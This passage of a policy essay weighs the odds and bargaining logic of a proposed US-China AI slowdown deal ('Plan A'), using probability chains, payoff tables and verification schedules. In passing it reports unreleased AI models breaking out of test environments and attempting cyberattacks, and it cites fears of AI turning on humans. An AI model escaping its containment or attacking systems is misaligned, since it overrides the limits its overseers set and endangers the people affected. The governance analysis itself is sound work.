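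The chance of a deal is then 8 percent with an accident plus 2 percent without one, or 10 percent in total. The chance of a deal that holds is 5.6 percent plus 0.4 percent, or 6 percent. Someone who ignored the connection would average durability over all futures to get 30 percent, then multiply that by 10 percent to get 3 percent, half the true figure. The error can also go the other way. If frightened governments sign quickly and lose interest once the fear wears off, treating the two steps as independent would make the plan look better than it is.

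Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. Multiplying this in as a third step would count some failures twice, because some of those catastrophes presumably follow the collapse of the deal. The estimate can still be used to check whether the figures fit together. They imply that out of 100 adopted deals, 85 avoid catastrophe and only 52 hold, so at least 33 of the 48 that collapse or become impaired must avoid catastrophe.

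That is more than two-thirds, which is surprising for a group that worries about a race resuming with far more compute. Perhaps many impaired deals would still achieve most of their purpose, or destroying data centres would work as intended. The two estimates may also come from different people or rest on different definitions. The authors would have to say which explanation is right, and their answer would show how much the plan depends on the deal lasting.

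In the August interview, Lawfare's host said that Kokotajlo had since raised his odds of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut his odds of Plan D, racing as fast as possible, from 30 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo did not dispute this. The change followed a July incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which an AI system broke out of its test environment. If the chance that an adopted deal holds is still 52 percent, the chance of a deal that is adopted and holds rises from about 8 to 9 percent. Plan A gained only 3 of the 10 percentage points that Plan D lost, and the rest went to other outcomes. Kokotajlo was also encouraged that a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

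If a forecaster's revisions show every piece of news making the favoured plan look more likely, a reviewer can fairly suspect motivated reasoning. Kokotajlo's published estimates of when advanced AI will arrive have moved in both directions. His median was 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027*, went as late as 2030 towards the end of 2025, and has since come back to about 2028. His odds for Plan A are too recent to check the same way.

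### Too many stages

A critic can misuse this method by dividing a plan into many stages, giving each a cautious probability, and multiplying them to get a total of almost zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. A commenter on the forum page for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* explains that the procedure can make nearly any proposition look unlikely, including ones about things that actually happen.

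Dividing a step into smaller ones doesn't change how likely it is. If the United States has a 15 percent chance of adopting Plan A, then the chances of the president proposing it, Congress funding it and the courts allowing it should still multiply to 15 percent, as they would at about 53 percent each. A critic who instead divides it into five steps and gives each a 50 percent chance gets about 3 percent, with no new evidence about American politics.

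The forum comment was about *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) submitted to a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The contest's judges had put the chance of this by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4 percent.

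Five of these probabilities were for things people would have to achieve, which were finding the right algorithms (60 percent), making AI learn faster than humans (40 percent), getting running costs below $25 an hour (16 percent), making cheap and capable robots (60 percent), and building enough chips and power plants (46 percent). Multiplied together, they come to about 1.1 percent. The other five were for avoiding derailment by regulation (70 percent), by delay that AI itself causes (90 percent), by war (70 percent), by pandemics (90 percent) and by depressions (95 percent). These multiply to 38 percent, and multiplying the two results gives 0.4 percent.

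They knew the weakness of their method, and wrote that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They checked for two errors, overlooking parallel routes and failing to make each estimate depend on the earlier steps, and thought they had avoided both. They had some grounds for thinking so, because they described the steps in general terms and adjusted for dependence. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster and would also run a higher risk of war.

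Even so, a little pessimism at each step greatly lowers the final estimate. The geometric mean of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten estimates (the relevant average when multiplying) is about 58 percent. If it had been 79 percent, the result would have been 10 percent, the bottom of the judges' range. A difference of about 20 points per step therefore changes the answer 25-fold, and they twice wrote "hard to say" about these questions.

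Another commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required more things to be true together than necessary. They agreed that AI was much worse than humans at learning quickly, but expected it to transform the economy long before it caught up. If so, the second step is unnecessary, and removing it alone multiplies the result by 2.5.

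Events since 2023 have favoured the critics, although there are still sixteen years to go. In November 2026, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Two weeks later, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. Even the slowed-down scenario in Plan A has AI matching the top experts in every field by 2035, while working faster and more cheaply.

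This evidence is mostly about software, and setting both software steps to 100 percent would raise the 2023 estimate to only 1.7 percent. The evidence matters more for the later steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much. But if AI does a growing share of research, success in software makes cheaper chips and better robots more likely, so the later estimates should rise along with the software ones. Some of the obstacles they listed, such as war or regulation, could still delay AI past 2043, and Plan A is itself an attempt to slow it down.

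An estimate for Plan A can contain the same two errors. The 2029 summit is only one way to reach an agreement. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Friedman, who finds Plan A implausible, would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections and treat something like Plan A as a distant endpoint.

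If three independent routes each had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. If all three would fail for the same reason, such as the Chinese government's refusal to admit inspectors, the chance would stay close to 5 percent. So a reviewer who adds alternative routes should also ask whether the same problem could block them all.

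### Recommending something unlikely

A recommendation with a 5 percent chance of adoption may be a good one, unlike a forecast with the same chance of coming true, because a recommendation's value depends on what would change if people tried to carry it out. Mowshowitz argues that any good plan to change the world involves causing things that would otherwise be improbable, though it shouldn't rely on too many of them.

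Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on humans under current conditions. If we use 60 percent to illustrate his view and compare it with his 15 percent for Plan A, each percentage point that advocates add to the chance of adoption would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 × (60 − 15), or 0.45 percentage points. The reduction is the same whether the chance of adoption started at 3 percent or 18 percent. A campaign that could raise a plan's chance of adoption from 3 to 6 percent might therefore be a better use of effort than a campaign for a more likely plan that nobody can influence.

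The result of this calculation depends on how dangerous the default path is. Someone who thinks it is fairly safe will see much less benefit in the plan and care more about its drawbacks. Mowshowitz says that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he doesn't know which of these worlds we are in. He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. People with very different probabilities could accept this, since each would expect to be proved right. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have crossed many supposed red lines before.

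Low odds are a serious problem for anyone who treats the recommendation as a forecast. If a company neglected its own safety work because it expected a treaty to slow everyone down, it would be relying on something that the treaty's own advocates consider unlikely. Kokotajlo doesn't make this mistake. He thinks researchers could probably solve alignment if governments carried out Plan A really well, but overall he expects that they won't solve it in time.

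It also matters which step has the low probability. The AI Futures Project writes that its proposal can happen if enough people advocate something good rather than the lesser evil. This is a fair point about adoption, which is unlikely partly because few people support the plan yet, so persuading more people would raise the odds. But the 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment applies after both governments have agreed. Reducing it would require a better agreement, and more support for the present one might not help.

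## Checking whether rivals would agree

More American support could make it likelier that a president proposes Plan A, but China would still have to accept. A government joins an agreement when it prefers joining to staying out, however good the agreement would be for everyone else. When a pathway contains a step like this, a reviewer can go through the parties one at a time and ask:

- What does this party gain?
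- What does it give up?
- What does it believe about AI, about its rivals and about its own prospects without a deal?

The reviewer then asks whether there is a deal that every party would prefer to no deal. Planners who want an agreement can easily skip the question about beliefs, because they expect everyone to end up sharing their own.

The answers combine in a simple way:

Least a country would accept = what it expects to win by racing − what the race would cost it + what the deal itself would cost it

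As an invented example, suppose that advanced AI will bring 100 points of lasting power and that the winner of a race takes them all. The American government gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning, and the Chinese government gives itself 40 percent. If each expects to lose only 5 points to accidents and the risk of war by racing, and nothing by making a deal, the United States will want at least 75 points from a deal and China at least 35. That adds up to 110, so no division of the 100 points would satisfy both. If each expects to lose 20 points by racing, they will want at least 60 and 20, and any deal that gives the United States between 60 and 80 points is better for both than racing.

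Real power doesn't divide this neatly, but the example shows what can rule out a deal. Both sides may be too confident of winning, or not afraid enough of the race. The deal itself may also do too much harm, for instance by letting inspectors see military secrets.

### Would China sign Plan A?

The AI Futures Project expects China to sign because it expects China to be behind. In the scenario, the United States leads in 2029 in both the quality of its AI and the amount of its compute, and the extra compute keeps widening the gap. The more powerful AI becomes, the more frightening it is to fall behind. The bargain looks roughly like this, combining points from the AI Futures Project and its critic Friedman:

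| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Less risk of losing control of AI, or of a few people using it to take power | American research, and time for Chinese companies to catch up |
| Gives up | Its lead, and its companies' research secrets | Secrecy about research linked to the military, and some Party control |
| Has to believe | Winning the race would be dangerous even for the winner | It would otherwise fall behind, with terrible results |

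The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2026), in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China will expect to fall behind. 1a3orn puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months, and lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and older types of chip. The American lead might shrink, or it might not be enough for the United States to dominate. Even if it is enough, Chinese leaders might not realise it. Only this last possibility directly affects whether China signs, since governments act on what they believe, but the first two make it harder for Chinese leaders to believe that the lead is enough.

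In a comment below the post, an author from the AI Futures Project conceded much of this. The commenter accepted that the argument for China wanting a deal is much weaker if China catches up, or doesn't realise that being a few months behind could be fatal, but said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind generally does. 1a3orn agreed.

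This reply works if the two governments agree about who is ahead. In the example, suppose China's estimate of its own chances rises from 40 to 60 percent while the American estimate falls from 80 to 60. If the race costs each side 20 points, each would accept 40, which leaves as much room for a deal as before, on better terms for China. But if China grows more confident and the United States doesn't, China would want at least 40 points and the United States at least 60, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Plan A therefore fares worst when both countries expect to win.

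That case is plausible. 1a3orn describes China as a rising and confident power. On the American side, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* puts democracies well ahead in compute and Chinese companies not far behind in model quality. It concludes that the main task is to avoid squandering the advantage.

Friedman thinks the obstacle to a deal is its terms. Access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier would attract China, but Washington is especially likely to refuse those concessions. A deal that kept the United States clearly ahead would look to Beijing like containment. He argues that both governments could fear uncontrolled AI and still fail to agree, because a shared danger doesn't determine which of them ends up stronger.

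A government that fears the race more will accept worse terms to avoid it, so fear makes compromise easier, though it doesn't settle whether rivals would agree. Friedman is right only if the governments are not that afraid or the deal requires them to give up too much. He argues the second point for China, whose leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a consortium that exposes their research, limits their military and weakens the Party.

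In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo explains why Washington might accept. The leading power has restrained itself before, in the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and he thinks it has more reason to do so with AI. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to explode by accident, but its AI systems could well turn on it. A president also can't use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but might be able to use superintelligence that way. These are good reasons for American voters and members of Congress to want a deal, but weaker ones for a president, who has to make the offer and would be giving up that power.

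In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. In the example, such a threat would lower what China could expect without a deal. It could also backfire. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain the country.

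A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research organisation, proposes offering China an equal share instead. The two governments would jointly fund a laboratory, adapt its AI model separately to each country's values, and split the compute for running it roughly equally. Perhaps neither government would want this, but a reviewer can at least test the offer because it is clear what each would get.

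### Settling disputes

1a3orn's other main objection is that the deal in Plan A is incomplete. The plan has detailed arrangements for monitoring how each country uses its compute and for destroying data centres if the deal fails, but almost nothing on how the two governments would decide what to allow.

The scenario includes one such dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The president telephones Xi Jinping. They bargain, yell and threaten each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban in both countries. The general rule is that the world bans whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

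1a3orn argues that countries normally sign agreements to get something better than this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for example, is supposed to produce different results from those the stronger country could impose. Under Plan A, each government could also cripple the other's economy during this bargaining, and might do so for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres. The Chinese government might also worry about an unstable American president.

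1a3orn adds that nuclear deterrence depends on clear signals, such as a missile launch detected by radar, whereas the sign of dangerous AI development might be a panel of experts who disagree.

The AI Futures Project author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. The author added that even without one, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would be a significant improvement on the present situation. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would also make governments less willing to sign. The author's reply doesn't address this objection, because a deal can be better than the status quo once it is running and still look too risky to enter. Leaving out the arrangement for destroying data centres, which Kokotajlo considers optional, would remove much of the risk, but the two governments would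 still have no agreed way to settle disagreements.

Kokotajlo's model for the missing half is the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to constant coordination, with their staffs in touch about who would do what and when. The coordination continued even though Soviet agents spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout. He expects Plan A to look more like this than like a treaty that the two sides sign and then carry out separately.

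The alliance against Germany is a fair precedent for cooperation without trust. But Germany was already at war with both countries, so neither had to persuade the other that the danger was real. The alliance also lasted only about four years, while Plan A's deal has to last at least eleven. Friedman would instead begin with concessions that each side can reverse, a third party to settle disputes, and notice periods for withdrawal. Knowing how to leave makes a deal easier to join, but an easy exit also gives each side less reassurance that the other will stay.

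### Waiting for others to understand

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, would require much more than Plan A. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and require approval for runs of more than 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 top-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

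Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of such an agreement, including the lost benefits of AI that would go unbuilt and the loss of the American lead. They also say governments don't yet have the political will for it.

The coalition has to include nearly every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if the two countries paused together. They expect other countries to sign once those countries understand the risks better and conclude that they need to coordinate. The coalition could encourage reluctant countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing economic sanctions.

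For most countries this plan passes the bargaining test fairly well, because a government that never came to fear superintelligence could still join for the benefits or to avoid the sanctions. Some would be in a strong bargaining position. Friedman mentions Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among those that would bargain for exemptions and guarantees. But nobody can use sanctions to force the United States and China into an agreement that they are supposed to lead, so the plan depends on those two governments coming to fear superintelligence.

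The same step appears in Plan A. Friedman criticises the AI Futures Project for expecting the Chinese Communist Party to revise its position when the stakes become evident, as if it disagreed only because it lacked information. 1a3orn similarly suspects the team of assuming that China will come to share the team's beliefs because they are true. A reviewer should therefore ask what would cause the change. An accident, a convincing experiment or public pressure could do it, and each needs its own probability. The planner also has to explain why the government would respond by slowing down, since a frightened government might decide to build faster.

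Events in 2026 provided a partial test, when several powerful unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development soon afterwards. The incidents seem to have persuaded these leaders, but they had not persuaded Trump by late September, when Xi visited Washington. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi was more measured, saying that the technology must develop under human control.

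An AI incident may affect Chinese leaders differently. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Americans interpret each new development by asking whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts in every field, is close. He said China's leaders consider the evidence without that conclusion in mind. An incident that an American safety researcher sees as a warning about superintelligence might look to Chinese leaders like a fault in one company's software.

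Other experts think China already takes AGI seriously. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls AGI a top priority for the Party's planners. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies are more focused on AGI than most people believe, but expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. If these experts are right, Chinese leaders could be convinced that AI will be powerful and still not want to stop, because to want that they would also need to believe that nobody can control it.

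The two plans depend on different beliefs. For Plan A to appeal to China as described, Chinese leaders have to fear that the United States will win the race. They could respond to that fear by signing, but also by spending more on their own AI. The draft agreement depends on both governments believing that nobody can win the race. If they believed this, bargaining would be much easier, because a lead in a technology that kills whoever builds it isn't worth defending. But this belief is harder to produce, and many experts don't hold it. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything.

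### Assuming too much hostility

Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts, thinks planners have made the opposite mistake. Viewed abstractly, the United States and China seem to have every incentive to race, so planners treat a race as the default and look for ways to make it safer. He argues that this makes racing seem normal and restraint seem naive, which helps bring the race about.

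Ngo compares them to the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union because his abstract reasoning left little room for the two countries to muddle through, as they did. He adds that even during the Cold War, American politics was mostly about other things, and the most intense racing was confined to the space programme.

Ngo expects AI to cause serious trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence. American parties already fear their opponents will use the technology against them, and the Chinese government cares a lot about stability. Leaders worried about their hold on power may prefer to go slowly whatever their rival does. He doesn't claim they certainly will, and his forecast is no better tested than the one he criticises. But it gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on either government trusting the other.

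Mowshowitz reports Larsen's reply that people do think and talk in terms of a race, especially in Washington, and that a scenario has to acknowledge this. Mowshowitz agrees, and expects that most readers would otherwise dismiss the story as unrealistic. This is a good answer about how to persuade Washington, but it doesn't address Ngo's worry that the race framing becomes truer as more people write this way.

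Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives some support to that worry. Under President Biden, the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips, partly because officials believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. China is now suspicious of safety talks, partly because of such restrictions.

In *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a set of payoff tables shows how expectations could matter this much. Each number below is how good an outcome is for one country:

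| View of the race | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held by people who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With greater dangers and a less certain prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, racing is better whatever the other country does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, the best choice depends on what each country expects. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one third. A government that could have cooperated would choose to race if its advisers convinced it that the rival would almost certainly race.

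Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so the real threshold could be much higher or lower than a third. The result also depends on their final step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. In the middle row, racing is never worse than holding back and is usually better. Someone who doubts that cooperation would bring large extra benefits, or who thinks the winner of a race could dominate everyone else, has no reason to accept the bottom row.

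The bargaining test can correct a planner who assumes too much hostility as well as one who assumes too little. Plan A is designed for two sides that don't trust each other, so it requires intrusive inspections, and accepting them would be one of China's main concessions. A planner who expects less hostility could ask for fewer inspections and might reach an agreement more easily, but a covert project could then evade the agreement more easily too.

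### What rivals have agreed so far

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the Cold War as evidence that rivals can cooperate substantially. They say that assessing how likely this is with AI is beyond the scope of their paper, but call cooperation "far from unrealistic" if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. They show that cooperation is possible, but rely on the same change of belief as Scher and colleagues.

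The Cold War precedent may also be less attractive in Beijing than in Washington. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took over a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One conversation doesn't establish what Chinese leaders think, but a planner who offers the Cold War as a model should consider how it looks to the other side.

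China and the United States also have a short record of talks on AI. Tsinghua University's research centre CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* describes their joint statement as terse but striking. Official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years, according to Thorbecke.

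US-China talks on AI restarted in the autumn of 2026. Days before Xi's visit to Washington, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

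The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government called them the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "AI" and says "super intelligence" instead, so the White House's name for the talks doesn't mean that the two governments discussed superintelligence in the sense used in Plan A.

Two weeks before the visit, Thorbecke had suggested a modest standard for such talks. They would succeed if each side learned enough about what the other fears from AI and is doing about it that suspicion stopped being an excuse for reckless acceleration. The new dialogue could meet that standard without limiting either country's AI development. The White House said the dialogue would convene by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

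These events are evidence that the two countries can at least talk. They also fit Friedman's list of worthwhile first steps, which includes crisis hotlines and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But they are weak evidence that China would accept Plan A, because neither government has given up much. Neither has admitted an inspector, declared its chips or limited a training run.

A reviewer might raise the chance of a broad agreement slightly after these talks, and should raise it much further if either government accepts a term that puts it at some disadvantage, even a small one, such as letting the other side inspect a single civilian data centre or reporting an embarrassing incident before anyone else discovers it.

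## Checking the time allowed for laws, treaties and inspection

Even governments that want a deal need time to write it, approve it and set up inspections. A planner who works backward from a fixed end date gives each institution whatever months remain, and the timing is even tighter if the start date is fixed too. In Plan A, the president proposes the deal in 2029 and research restarts under the new rules in 2030, so everything those rules depend on has to happen between those dates or start earlier.

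Planners can work backward from the end date by subtracting the usual length of each step, which gives the latest date on which work can begin. If that date has already passed, they have to postpone the goal or drop a step, not shorten the steps until they fit.

A reviewer can find steps that were given too little time by rebuilding the schedule forward from the first step. The new schedule lists drafting, ratification, staffing, equipment and disputes separately, with how long each takes and what has to happen first. Diplomats can negotiate while engineers build sensors, but nobody can install a sensor in a foreign data centre until an agreement allows it. The total time therefore depends on the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another.

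### A schedule for inspections

The schedule below is for verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a secure device to sit beside existing AI chips would take one to two years to develop, and about another year to mass-produce and install. The other durations are invented for illustration.

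| Task | Months | Cannot start until |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the devices and try them in a few data centres | 18 | Someone pays for it |
| Have outside experts attack them, and fix the faults | 6 | The trials succeed |
| Manufacture them | 6 | The faults are fixed |
| Negotiate the agreement | 6 | Both governments want one |
| Ratify it and pass laws admitting inspectors | 6 | Negotiators finish the text |
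| Recruit and train inspectors | 9 | Negotiators finish the text |
| Install the devices | 6 | Devices, laws and inspectors are all ready |
| Settle the first disputes about the readings | 3 | Inspectors have installed the devices |

These tasks add up to 60 months. If work on the devices and the negotiations starts in January 2029, and each later task starts as soon as it can, the whole job takes 39 months and ends in March 2032. The devices determine the end date because they take 30 months to be ready, while the laws and the inspectors are ready after 15.

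Suppose engineers start on the devices two years earlier, in January 2027. The job then ends in December 2030, 24 months after the president's proposal. The two-year head start saves only 15 months because the inspectors have become the slowest part. Starting on the devices even earlier would save no more time. To finish by the end of 2030, engineers would have to begin by October 2027, and the negotiators could not be even a month late.

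The result is sensitive to the estimates. If engineers could develop the devices and fix the faults within 12 months, the version that starts in 2029 would take 27 months instead of 39. The reviewer learns most from finding the task that determines the end date, because speeding up any other task won't make the work finish sooner.

A delay would not necessarily ruin Plan A, because the initial halt on new training runs could last longer. But if a halt planned for one year lasted three, both governments would be under pressure to restart training before the checks worked.

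### What inspectors could use now

Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology to monitor data centres would take one to two years to get ready. He says he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. "Ready" could mean that a prototype works, that it has survived attempts to fool it, or that it is running in every large data centre in both countries, and these stages could be years apart.

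*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how such monitoring might work. A data centre's operator declares what its chips have been doing. Devices on the cables between the chips record random samples of the traffic, and inspectors look for anything that doesn't fit the declaration. Inspectors can also rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers they trust, to see if they get roughly the same results. Power meters help to show whether the declaration is complete, because chips that drew much more power than the declared work needed may have been doing undeclared work too.

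Technical reports from 2024 and 2025 found some inspection methods nearly ready and others years away. In one of these reports, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres.

| Method | State in 2024–25 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres, counting chips, installing cameras | Feasible | None, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
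| Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff | Nearly ready | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Devices added to existing chips or networks | Not ready | Perhaps several months (Harack and colleagues); 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| A shared data centre that both sides trust | Not ready | Possibly years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New chips with secure monitoring built in | Not ready | 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |

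The figure of several months covers only making a device, which is one part of a working system, so it does not settle the matter in Plan A's favour. Harack and colleagues also judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that this would be possible after five years of serious effort. Besides the devices, their preferred design needs the shared data centre, where both sides can run tests on secret material without seeing it. They write that the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the network devices at scale are still largely unknown.

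Baker and colleagues say that precise checks might need one device for every data-centre AI chip, which means making and installing millions. One per server rack would be much easier but less accurate. Building the checks into the chips would give inspectors the clearest view, but chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million top-end chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

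Governments can make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, though this exposes more secrets. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with physical access to a data centre could do much of what the advanced devices would do. But counting chips doesn't show inspectors what the chips are computing. They would need to know this under Plan A, which lets companies continue training AI within limits. Under Plan S, the proposed shutdown of frontier development, inspectors could rely more on counting chips and confirming that they are switched off, so the wait for better technology would matter less.

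Relying on whistleblowers is the easiest early option and the nearest to ready, but by 2029, when Plan A begins, it may be less effective than it is today. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a violation involving that many people would be hard to keep secret. As AI takes over more of the research, a cheating government would need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

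Some of the work has started since these reports appeared. The engineering firm Amodo, which wrote *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is building a pilot that reruns declared work on one rack of Nvidia chips. The blogger nacicankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on what a minimum system should contain and are finishing papers on its design. Larsen says that parts of the work on restricting existing chips to running AI models, not training new ones, are in progress but that more is needed.

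One to two years seems plausible for a first working system. That seems too short for a system that both governments trust in every large data centre, unless they accept large errors or very intrusive inspections. The clock also starts only when someone funds a serious effort, and funding has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, and expected another $2–10 million for related work in 2025. The Washington think tank IFP has proposed a consortium of government and industry to prototype and deploy the technology.

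### How the authors found the gap

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the Plan A team discovered this problem by writing the story. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Then they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So, earlier in the story, they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. They say this also changed what they think governments should do first.

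A proposal that only called for a verified agreement might never have shown that the work had to begin years before the summit. The paper also sensibly moves the start of the work earlier instead of assuming that engineers would finish it faster.

Still, they added the programme to make the story work. The authors are entitled to assume that the US decides to start it, but its success is a prediction. A reviewer should ask how the scenario would change if the programme ran two years late, or if it produced devices that American experts trusted and Chinese experts did not. Having Chinese engineers help design and test the devices would reduce the second risk, but they would probably have to start before the two governments had agreed to anything.

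### How long AI laws are taking

Recent laws give a rough idea of how long it takes to put AI rules into practice after politicians have decided on them.

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026 for some and August 2027 for others. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start. It postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

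In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) notes that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. If a new president took up the same bill in January 2029 and Congress passed it immediately, they would start in July 2030. Plan A has research restarting in 2030, so the measures would come too late for the restart unless it happened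 late in the year.

These dates don't show how fast a government could act in an emergency. Legislators often delay the start of a law to give companies time to prepare, and a frightened Congress could make a law effective the day it passed. Three examples are also too few to give an average. But the European delay arose because the standards weren't ready, even though lawmakers had set the date. A legislature can remove a waiting period by voting, but it can't produce finished standards, trained inspectors or tested devices that way.

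All three examples also involve either a single country or, in the European case, governments that already make laws together. An agreement between the United States and China would need similar preparations in both countries, and the two would also have to agree on how each country's inspectors may behave in the other.

### When crises speed things up

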